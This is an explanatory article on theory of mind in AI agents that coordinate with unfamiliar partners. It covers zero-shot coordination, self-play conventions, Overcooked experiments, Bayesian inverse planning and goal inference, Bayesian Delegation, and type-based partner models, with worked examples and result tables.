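# Theory of mind as a design principle for AI agents that coordinate with unseen partners

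## Why coordinating with a stranger is hard

An unseen partner is a human or AI teammate that an agent has not trained with or agreed anything with beforehand. Examples are two self-driving cars from different manufacturers meeting at a junction, or a household robot working alongside a visitor who starts to clear the table. How well the agent's actions work depends on what its partner does, but the agent has little or no record of the partner's behavior to help it predict that.

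Researchers prepare agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners in two main ways. In the first, the agent has an explicit model of what partners may want or how they may behave, and infers during the encounter which kind of partner it faces. This approach is inspired by theory of mind, the human ability to ascribe goals, beliefs and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. In the second, designers train a policy (a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action) with simulated partners and then keep it fixed. In a smaller body of work, the agent helps without inferring its partner's goal. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs an explicit model of its partner or can get the same benefit from training alone.

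### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that cooperates well with teammates it does not control and has not met. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, Bowling and McCracken raised the problem in 2005. Stone and colleagues set it out as a formal challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions. The agent has had no chance to train with its teammates or to agree on roles and signals with them. It cannot change the rules by which they behave, though its actions may influence what they do. The agent and its teammates share an objective, though some teammates may also have private ones that do not conflict with it. The survey's running example is drop-in soccer, where a player may guess from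 a stranger's speed that they would make a good striker, but cannot train with the team before kick-off.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner from the first encounter, with no further training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as a question for designers. If several firms build driverless cars without consulting one another, which learning method should they all adopt so that the cars can share the road? The partner here is a stranger, but it was also designed to meet strangers, whereas an ad hoc teammate may have had no such preparation.

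A game with ten levers shows how much the difference between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork matters. Two players each pull one lever, once, without communicating. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. The nine are unlabeled, so the players cannot single one out. Two zero-shot players can both choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that differs from the rest, and they score 0.9. An ad hoc agent may instead face partners that each settled on one of the nine while training with somebody else. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent facing a mix of such partners can do no better than pick among the nine at random, for an expected score of 1/9. The tenth lever would earn it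 nothing, since none of these partners ever pulls it.

Hu and colleagues also distinguished zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork by whether the agent learns during play. Their agent gets no time to update its policy once it meets its partner, whereas an ad hoc agent typically learns its teammates' habits as they play. Later work makes this distinction less sharply. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates receive identical rewards. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any new partner that an agent meets without additional training, and its agent does adapt during play. A frozen policy can also adapt if it has memory, because its input then includes everything the partner has done so far.

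### How self-play produces private conventions

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a reward (a number that scores the result) and shift their policy towards whatever earned more. In a fully cooperative task both partners receive the same reward. In self-play, agents play with those they trained with. In cross-play, they play with agents from separate training runs. Write J(x, y) for the average total reward when policy x fills the first role and policy y the second. If run A produces the pair (A₁, A₂) and run B the pair (B₁, B₂), then:

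- self-play score of A = J(A₁, A₂)
- cross-play score of A and B = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Cross-play pairs agents from two separate training runs, which may use identical code and differ only in their random seeds. This makes it an easy first test. An agent that cannot work with a near-copy of its own partner is unlikely to work with a person.

Self-play agents often fail the test, because they settle on private conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both partners follow it. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that meet head on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a payoff table that fits the robots' situation, if the first two actions stand for the two swerves and the third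 for slowing down:

| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

During self-play, the robots happen to choose one swerve slightly more often. Each robot then earns more by matching it, until both always choose it and earn 2. Another run may settle on the other swerve, which works just as well. When robots from many runs meet, half the pairs earn 2 and half earn −2, for an average of 0. Slowing down would have earned 1 with any partner, but robots trained by self-play don't learn to do it because matching swerves earns them 2.

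The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. In 2020 Hu and colleagues tested one of the strongest learning methods of the day, and its agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its cross-play partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

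Forkel and colleagues have since nearly closed this gap by giving agents a much larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices varied during training, which stops an accidental lead from growing. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents of this kind score 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play. Yet the same agents average only 4.41 with a community-built bot that follows conventions popular among human players, even though that bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Agreement between runs of one method is necessary for working with strangers, but far from sufficient.

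### The Overcooked environment

Much of the evidence in this area comes from a cooking game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game usually lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

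Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained through self-play kept rigid habits when they played a cooking game with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and they kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and stood waiting beside it while the human filled the other.

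Conventions explain only part of this difficulty. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that many agents fail simply because a new partner leads them into situations they have never experienced. To test this, they started the agents' training games from a wide range of positions, collected from games between mismatched pairs. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so no convention could spread between runs. The table gives average scores for the five original kitchens, self-play first and cross-play second.

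| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Ordinary training | Varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook's position suits a different job | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a shared loop | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can finish a soup alone | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
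| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The gap almost vanishes in Forced Coordination and shrinks by more than half in Counter Circuit. A method that outperforms its rivals in the original Overcooked may therefore do so because it moves more reliably in unusual situations, and very little because it understands its partner better. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 in response. It limits what each cook can see and hides information such as the current recipe. In some kitchens, the pair must also establish a convention while they play.

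For a time, every method failed in these kitchens. In the simpler of the two that require partners to form a convention during play, self-play agents averaged 145 with their own partners and −81 in cross-play. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported that coding agents, language models that can write, run and revise programs, largely close the gap. They asked each agent to write a policy that would work with independently written partners, and let it test drafts only in self-play. In the same kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play. Two runs of one language model share everything it learned from its training text, so they are not complete strangers, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this may help. But programs by models from different companies also worked together, with somewhat larger gaps in some pairings.

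### Theory of mind, in psychology and in engineering

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to understand others by attributing mental states to them, including states that differ from one's own. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. It is a "theory" because nobody observes another mind directly. People infer beliefs and desires from behaviour, then use them to explain what someone did or predict what they will do next. Children usually understand that others want different things before they understand that others can believe something false.

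Engineers use the term "theory of mind" more narrowly. An agent has it if it represents a hypothesis about its partner separately from its knowledge of the task, updates that hypothesis from the partner's behaviour, and uses the result to plan its own actions. The hypothesis may concern a goal ("she is fetching an onion"), a habit ("he only uses the left pot") or a skill. The definition doesn't require the partner to have a mind or the agent to understand one, so a program qualifies if it keeps a probability for each of a dozen possible partners and acts on those probabilities.

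### A worked example: the signalling game

Ni and colleagues describe a game simple enough to show the benefit of this. Two players, Alice and Bob, play 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. Alice may also pass, but she has no reason to if she has a working code. Bob sees her action but not the number. He can guess the number, for +1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. Bob then learns the number, even if he passed.

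Alice's convention assigns a different one of four actions to each of four numbers, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible conventions. Suppose that Bob meets an Alice he has never played with, that she keeps to one convention throughout, and that all 24 are equally likely.

Suppose Bob trained in self-play and always decodes actions by his old partner's convention. He would score 16 points with that partner. With the new Alice, he is right a quarter of the time, so he averages ¼ − ¾ = −½ points per round and −8 for the whole game. If he has no memory, no other way of guessing does better, because every action is equally likely to mean any number. His best option is to pass every time and score 0.

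Now give Bob a memory and let him cross out conventions that do not fit what he has seen. Whenever Alice repeats an action he already understands, he guesses correctly and earns 1. When she uses a new one after he has learned the meaning of k others, it could stand for any of the 4 − k remaining numbers. A guess is then worth 2/(4 − k) − 1 on average:

| Actions already understood | Conventions still possible | Value of guessing at a new action | Best choice |
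|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | −½ | Pass |
| 1 | 6 | −⅓ | Pass |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Pass or guess |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | Guess |

Bob learns the number even when he passes. His expected score is therefore zero only in the three rounds when Alice uses her first, second and third distinct actions. He earns 1 in every other round, for a total of 16 − 3 = 13. (The exact figure is 13.0001, because there is about a 1 in 11,000 chance that Alice uses fewer than three distinct actions in 16 rounds.) The third distinct action appears, on average, after 1 + 4/3 + 2 ≈ 4.3 rounds, and from then on Bob plays as well as a partner who had trained with Alice from the start.

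This Bob has all three parts of an engineer's theory of mind: a list of hypotheses about Alice, a rule for ruling them out, and a choice between guessing and passing that depends on which remain. A recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, could in principle learn to play exactly the same way from reward alone, without anyone writing down the list, if it trained with enough different Alices.

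Networks can learn to model their partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a recurrent network with no component for modelling partners to play Overcooked with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. In games with new partners, they could read each partner's speeds from the network's memory with increasing accuracy as the game went on. Training produced a good partner model mainly when one was useful. The speeds were much harder to recover when the network had trained without being able to decide which job its partner did.

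The dispute is thus over how an agent should acquire its ability to infer and what its designers must supply. For the Bob with a list, they must list the conventions, set their starting probabilities and assume that Alice never switches. The Bob with a trained network needs practice partners varied enough that memorising a few codes is not enough, and a training process that finds the adaptive solution. Training can fail to find that solution. Ni and colleagues tried both a single trained policy and explicit inference on this game, and report that the single policy became less adaptive as the set of practice partners grew.

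## The case for inferring the partner's goal

In the signalling game, Bob can work from a list of Alice's possible conventions because there are only 24. A stranger could move around a kitchen in too many ways to list, but a designer can list the goals a cook may have, such as fetching an onion or delivering a soup, and use a planning program to predict how someone with each goal would act. An agent that compares these predictions with its partner's actual movements can infer the partner's goal.

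An agent that infers its partner's goal can predict the partner's actions by planning for that goal, so it needs no record of the partner's past behaviour. If the layout or the task changes, it can plan again for the same goal. Every step the partner takes is evidence about its goal, so a few steps are often enough to tell two goals apart. A person can also read the agent's beliefs, because they are probabilities attached to named goals.

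### Inverse planning

Inverse planning infers a partner's goal by finding which goal would make the observed actions sensible. It is the reverse of planning, which works out actions from a goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. The paper opens with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. An onlooker may suppose that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has finished an errand and is hurrying to the next one. Both explanations give her a goal that would make her movements reasonable.

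The calculation needs a list of goals, a prior and a likelihood. The prior P(g) is the probability that the agent gives to goal g before the partner has done anything. The likelihood P(a | s, g) is the probability that a partner with goal g would take action a in situation s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines them:

P(g | actions so far) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

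The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent calculates the right-hand side for every goal on its list, then divides each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. These revised probabilities are the posterior.

The likelihoods come from a planner. For each goal, it computes Q_g(s, a), the total reward that the partner can expect from taking action a now and then pursuing g as well as possible. The agent turns these values into probabilities:

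P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q_g(s, a))

This is noisy rationality, the assumption that a partner picks better actions more often, but not always. The number β sets how reliable the partner is: at β = 0 it acts at random, and at large β it almost always takes the best action. The agent must assume some noise, because if it assumed a perfect partner, a single misstep would give the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes the formula as a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic mistakes. The formula does not account for people who make the same mistake every time.

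Designers need a source for β. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which studies a person and a machine steering together, fits its model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. A model fitted this way can be used with a new person immediately. "No experience of the partner" therefore means no experience of this particular partner, and the model may still depend on data from other people.

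### A worked example: two stations in a corridor

Suppose a partner stands in the middle of a corridor, with an onion station three steps to the left and a dish station three steps to the right. The partner can only step left or right, each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1. The agent initially assigns equal probability to both goals. The partner then steps left.

For a partner who wants onions, stepping left leaves two more steps, for a total cost of 3, so Q = −3. Stepping right would leave four more, so Q = −5. The probability that this partner steps left is

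e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

For a partner who wants dishes, the two values swap, so it steps left with probability 0.12. Because the priors are equal, the posterior for the onion station is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. Each further step left multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and each step right divides them by the same amount.

| Steps observed | Odds for the onion station | Probability |
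|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Left | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Left, left | 54.6 to 1 | 98% |
| Left, left, right | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Two steps are nearly conclusive. How quickly the agent becomes confident depends on β, the prior and the layout. The first step makes the onion station only 73% likely with β = 0.5, but 98% likely with β = 2. If the agent had initially thought dishes three times as likely as onions, one step left at β = 1 would make the onion station 71% likely. If both stations had been at the left end of the corridor, the agent would have learned nothing from the same two steps about which one the partner wanted.

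### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

The agent can now predict the partner's next action by averaging the action probabilities under each goal, weighted by the goal's posterior probability. After the partner takes one step left, the probability that it steps left again is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%.

The same calculation works in a layout the agent has never seen. Suppose the partner has taken two steps left, and someone then swaps the stations and moves the partner back to the middle. Judging by past movements alone, the agent would expect another step left. If the partner still has the same goal, the goal model predicts a step right with 87% probability, because the onions are now on the right.

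*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) uses a man called Bob to show the difference between knowing a partner's habits and knowing his goal. The pattern "Bob often goes left, then up" may hold in only one room, but "Bob likes ice cream" helps predict what he will do anywhere that sells it. Baker and colleagues contrast their method with earlier systems that had to be given the probability of each action for each goal, or estimate it from a large set of observed behaviour. Their method uses a planner, which can calculate those probabilities for a new situation.

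People appear to reason in much this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked places, and stopped each animation partway to ask where the dot was heading. While the dot's path suited two goals equally well, participants rated the two about equally likely. When it turned towards one of them, their ratings shifted sharply. The model that best fit these judgements, of those tested, allowed the goal to change along the way, whereas a model with one fixed goal has to treat any real change of mind as noise.

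This evidence is about how people interpret others, so it supports goal models only indirectly. An agent could predict its partner well and still choose its own actions badly, or coordinate well without predicting anything. To test the claim about coordination, researchers had to build agents that inferred a partner's goal and acted on it.

### Bayesian Delegation

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents such an agent for a cooking game modelled on Overcooked. Cooks chop tomatoes and lettuce, plate them and deliver them, and the kitchens and recipes differ from those of Carroll and colleagues. The agent uses a method called Bayesian Delegation to infer which part of the recipe each cook is working on.

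It starts from a recipe divided into sub-tasks. In each one, a cook brings two things together, such as a tomato and a knife or chopped lettuce and a plate. A sub-task becomes available when its preconditions hold, so the cooks can't plate chopped lettuce until one of them has chopped it. The order is otherwise open, so once both vegetables in a salad are ready, the cooks can combine them first, plate the lettuce first or plate the tomato first.

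Next, the agent lists the possible allocations of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two available sub-tasks, there are four. The cooks split the work in two of them and share a sub-task in the other two. The agent uses the state of the kitchen to give each allocation a prior probability. Allocations that include an unavailable sub-task get zero, and among the rest, those the cooks could finish sooner get more. The agent resets these priors whenever a sub-task becomes available or a cook completes one.

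The agent then watches and updates:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × the product, over all time steps and all cooks, of exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q measures how well a cook's action serves the sub-task that the allocation gives that cook. The agent includes its own actions in the product and ignores what it privately intends, as if it were an outsider watching both cooks. The agent does this because both cooks see the same history, so two agents that reason this way tend to reach the same conclusion about who is doing what. They may still differ a little, since each runs its own planner and the planner is partly random.

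Finally, the agent takes the most probable allocation and plans its next action. If the cooks have separate jobs, it first predicts the partner's route, assuming everyone else stands still, then finds its own best route given that prediction. If they share a job, it plans as if a single planner controlled both cooks and carries out its own part of the joint plan. Joint plans can include passing a tomato across a counter, although nobody programmed that move.

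### What the cooking experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested nine combinations of three kitchens and three recipes, using 20 random seeds. A game ended when the cooks delivered the dish or after 100 time steps. They compared Bayesian Delegation with four agents that each lacked some part of it. None of the five learned from practice games, so "self-play" here means only that both cooks use the same method. The table gives the average number of time steps, where lower is better.

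| Agent | What it lacks | With a copy of itself | With the other four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | – | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starting probabilities based on the kitchen | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Updating from the cooks' actions | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | Allocations in which cooks share a job | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | Any representation of the partner's job | 71.1 | 63.4 |

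Bayesian Delegation ranked first in both columns. In teams of three it took 34.5 steps, while Fixed Beliefs slowed to 41.3. Updating beliefs helped most when a recipe allowed several orders and neither cook could finish alone. Agents that never updated their beliefs sometimes stood facing each other, one with a plate and one with the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

The mixed pairings bear more directly on unseen partners, and in them Bayesian Delegation's lead over Uniform Priors is within the margin of error. Each agent type faced a slightly different set of partners, so it is fairer to compare results with the same partner than to use the averages in the last column. With a Divide and Conquer partner, Bayesian Delegation took 59.1 steps, Fixed Beliefs 60.4 and a second Divide and Conquer agent 71.6. With a Greedy partner, Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps,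 Fixed Beliefs 63.3 and Divide and Conquer 70.6. Updating beliefs therefore saved between one and four steps, while being able to represent a shared sub-task saved about twelve.

Inference cannot help an agent find a form of cooperation it cannot represent. Divide and Conquer updates its beliefs by inverse planning, just as Bayesian Delegation does, yet it did no better than Greedy, which infers nothing. In the kitchen that a counter splits in two, the cooks have to pass things across, and an agent that considers only separate jobs cannot plan for that.

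The starting probabilities mattered too. Among identical pairs, removing them added 15 steps, while removing the updates added about 2. These probabilities come from an estimate of which jobs the cooks could finish soonest and contain no information about the partner. Two agents with the same task model will tend to make the same estimate. So part of what looks like understanding a partner is a good sense of what needs doing next.

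These experiments also do not show how a complete explicit model compares with its main rival, a well-trained policy. All five agents used the same recipe structure and planner, so comparing them shows only which parts of an explicit model are useful. Wang and colleagues tried to train agents on whole recipes with two reinforcement learning methods, Q-learning and its neural-network version DQN, but these never succeeded within the available computing budget.

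No human played with these agents. In the journal version, *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 60 participants instead watched two cooks in the same kind of scenes and rated what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their ratings better than the other four agents did, though its one adjustable number, β, had been set at 1.3 to fit these ratings.

### Playing with people

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, tested goal inference with human partners in their own version of Overcooked. They built two planning agents that both knew the recipe and chose among sub-tasks by weighing reward against distance. The only difference was that one ignored what its partner was doing, while the other inferred the partner's sub-task. The second agent started with equal probabilities for every sub-task the partner might be pursuing and updated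 them from the partner's latest action. If the agent and its partner were pursuing the same sub-task and the partner was closer, the agent chose a different one.

Of 111 participants, 27 played with the agent that ignored them, 28 played with the agent that inferred their sub-task, and the rest played in pairs with each other. Everyone played in five kitchens for 500 time steps each and could not communicate. A dish earned 150 points if served the moment its order appeared, minus 1 point for each time step of delay.

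Inferring the partner's goal raised the score of human–agent teams by about 122 points per kitchen, with a 95% confidence interval from 70 to 174. For scale, two agents without inference averaged between 131 and 998 points, depending on the kitchen. The benefit was much smaller when the partner was another program, at 61 points if that program also used inference and 27 if it did not. Pairs of humans still scored highest.

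Relative to what two agents without inference could score, the gain was largest in kitchens where the stations were far apart. This fits the mechanism, since inference helps here by stopping two cooks from walking to the same place, and avoiding a longer trip saves more time. Lim and colleagues also expected a large gain in two kitchens where each cook's position suited different jobs, but did not find one.

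An untrained agent thus became a better partner for people by adding one step of inference and one rule for giving way. However, the control was weak, since it was the same planner without goal inference. Neither agent could invent new strategies. Some human pairs, for example, learned to pass ingredients over a chopping board, which the agents could not do. For this reason, Lim and colleagues regard goal inference and deep reinforcement learning as complementary.

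### Faster inference, and partners who plan badly

In its basic form, inverse planning requires the agent to work out the best course of action for every goal it is considering, from every situation that might arise, before it can interpret any of its partner's actions. In anything larger than a small maze, this computation can take longer than the task itself.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) reduces the computation needed to infer a partner's goal by assuming that the partner also has limited computation for planning. People seldom plan everything in advance. They think a few moves ahead, act, and think again. The paper's method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, models the partner as a planner that examines a limited number of possible situations, heads towards a promising one, and replans on arrival. The agent keeps a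 set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, so it doesn't have to compute a complete plan for every goal. When the partner moves, the agent extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move, and replaces those that have become implausible.

This model also interprets mistakes better. In the corridor, a partner who goes left, left and then right looks like someone who slipped once. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, a player heads for a gem behind two locked doors, takes one key, and turns back after realising that a second is needed. An agent that assumes noisy actions treats the return as a series of slips, so it keeps favouring the wrong gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search can explain the whole path as a short-sighted plan followed by a better one. Eight people judged the same path, and their ratings correlated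 at 0.99 with Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.80 with the noisy-action method. Over ten paths, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51.

On large problems, the newer method took much less computing time than the older one, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a full policy for each goal. The table shows each method's average computing time per step and how often it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the partner's path.

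| Task | Goals | Accuracy, new / older | Seconds per step, new / older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% / 92% | 2.55 / 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% / 33% | 0.86 / 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% / 56% | 4.15 / 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% / 5% | 28.0 / 1,069 |

The taxi problem has only 125 possible situations, so solving it fully takes little computation and is more accurate. In the gem and server tasks, the older method did no better than guessing because it ran out of computation before its policies converged. Most partners in these tests were programs that planned the way the new method assumes. When tested on the moves of five people, the new method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task.

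Later versions run much faster. Zhi-Xuan, in *Research Statement*, reports 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor. Zhi-Xuan (2025), in the MIT thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes inference that runs faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals. Computing time is therefore no longer a general objection to goal models, at least in tasks that a designer can describe to a symbolic planner. The thesis also extends the approach to spoken requests. If someone sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant can infer that it should bring three of each.

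Two papers estimate likelihoods without such a description. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model generate plausible actions for each goal a person may have in a building task, then compares them with what the person did. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses the agent's own action controller to estimate how likely the agent would be to make the partner's move if it were carrying out a given skill. When the partner's behaviour no longer fits the estimate, the agent can interrupt what it is doing and plan again. Neither method assumes that the partner plans well, but the first assumes that people act as a language model predicts, and the second assumes that the partner acts as the agent would.

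### Readable beliefs

An agent that infers goals has beliefs about its partner that people can inspect. Wang and colleagues argue that people can find out why a cook did something by looking up what it believed at that moment. Suppose a cook leaves a tomato unchopped. If it gave a 90% probability to its partner being on the way to chop it, the fault lies in the inference, whereas a probability of 10% would place the fault in the planning. A designer can then change only the faulty part, whether that is the prior, the list of goals or the planner.

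Many trained policies offer no comparable record, though the difference is one of degree. Mon-Williams and colleagues could read a partner's speeds from a trained network's memory, but they had to know which traits to look for. A goal model has labels from the start, but they cover only the goals on its list. If the partner wants something else, the agent may assign 98% probability to the nearest wrong goal.

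Explicit probabilities also let an agent account for its uncertainty. Suppose the agent in the corridor saves 1 point by committing now to the station it thinks its partner will not use, and loses 10 if it is wrong and the two collide. After one step, the expected value of committing is 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 10, or about −0.3, so the agent should wait. An agent that acted only on its best guess would commit at this point. After two steps, the expected value is about +0.8, so the agent should commit.

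Bayesian Delegation acts on its single best guess. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) examines the drawbacks of this approach for robot vehicles meeting at an intersection. A planner that used the whole posterior kept a greater minimum distance from the other vehicle than one that used only the most likely intention, both when the other vehicle was aggressive and when the robot could safely pass ahead of it. In the second case, the planner that used the whole posterior was also more efficient. The single-guess planner made overconfident moves, and sometimes both vehicles entered the intersection together and had to brake.

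An uncertain agent can also seek better evidence. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a cooking robot that chooses actions intended to get people to reveal their goals. The paper compares this approach with an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation, because that method learns only from what the person happens to do.

### Partners with motives of their own

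In all the cooking games, the agent could take for granted that its partner wanted to help. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, drop that assumption. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, infers how much other players care about anyone but themselves. It values a partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner follows the same rule:

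value to the agent = own payoff + (partner's payoff × probability that the partner is also a Reciprocator)

Suppose Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. His expected gain from giving is 3p − 1, where p is the probability he assigns to her being a Reciprocator, so he gives if p is above one third. The simulations start p at one half, so Bob begins by cooperating. If Alice instead moves first and keeps her point, p falls to about 2% and Bob doesn't give. This assumes that players make mistakes 2.5% of the time and that a player who isn't a Reciprocator is equally likely to be selfish or altruistic.

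If Bob had already refused to give, Alice's refusal would mean something else, because a Reciprocator would also withhold help from someone who seemed selfish. To interpret her refusal, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. As in Bayesian Delegation, he does this by working out what an outsider would conclude from the events he and Alice have both seen.

The strongest result for the transfer argument comes from a setting in which the number of options and their costs and benefits change every game, and no option carries a label such as "cooperate". Classic strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, cannot operate there because there is no move to copy. In simulated evolution against selfish and altruistic players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs met for three or more rounds. With nine rounds, it remained the most common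 until players made errors in about 30% of their actions. It also outcompeted tit-for-tat and other established strategies in most versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game researchers designed those strategies for.

It had an advantage that an agent among strangers would lack, because its prior covered the other kinds of player in the simulation and so always included the partner's true type. It was also sensitive to misunderstanding. When players met only once and judged each other by watching, selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions, because the observers then drew different conclusions while assuming they had all seen the same thing.

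## The case for treating the partner as one of several types

Goal models work best with partners who plan sensibly, and many partners do not. A cook may use only the left pot out of habit, forget the dish every time, or copy whatever the other cook did last. An agent can allow for such partners by working from a list of types instead of goals. A type is a complete description of how a partner might behave. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat it as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action.

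Since the program can use the whole history, a type can include habits, repeated mistakes and learning. One type might be a cook who chooses pots at random at first and gradually settles on whichever is usually free. A goal, a planner and a value of β also make up a type, because together they give a probability for every action. Each of the 24 conventions in the signalling game is a type as well.

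However, a type need not include the reason for a partner's behaviour, so it may not predict what the partner will do in a new task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. The person may prefer to do something else or may be unable to lift it. A type that only reproduces the behaviour does not distinguish between these reasons, but the difference matters when the next chore involves lifting.

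Tisnikar and colleagues have their agent infer what its partner can do. The agent considers possible sets of abilities, simulates how the pair would have done the last task under each, and favours the sets whose simulations match what happened. It can then use the estimate in a different task. The method did not work well on people at first. In 225 Overcooked recordings from 15 participants, people's play often differed from the one plan the simulation produced. Comparing each recording with a range of plausible plans improved the estimates substantially.

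### From Harsanyi's games to ad hoc teamwork

The idea of types comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 studied games in which players lack information about one another. For example, a seller may not know how much a buyer would pay. The seller's best price depends on what the buyer would accept, which depends on what the buyer believes about the seller, and so on indefinitely. Harsanyi avoided this regress by treating everything a player privately knows as a single type. He assumed that chance assigns the types and that all players know the probabilities. Each player can then choose the action with the best average payoff over the types the others may have. The players' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when no player could raise their average payoff by changing strategy alone.

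An agent working with strangers has no such shared knowledge of the probabilities, and Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, call the assumption impractical for this setting. An equilibrium also prescribes what every player should do, while a designer controls only one of them. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork therefore kept the types but dropped the shared probabilities and the equilibrium. The designer lists the possible types, the agent forms its own beliefs about which one its partner is, and the partner need not reason about types at all.

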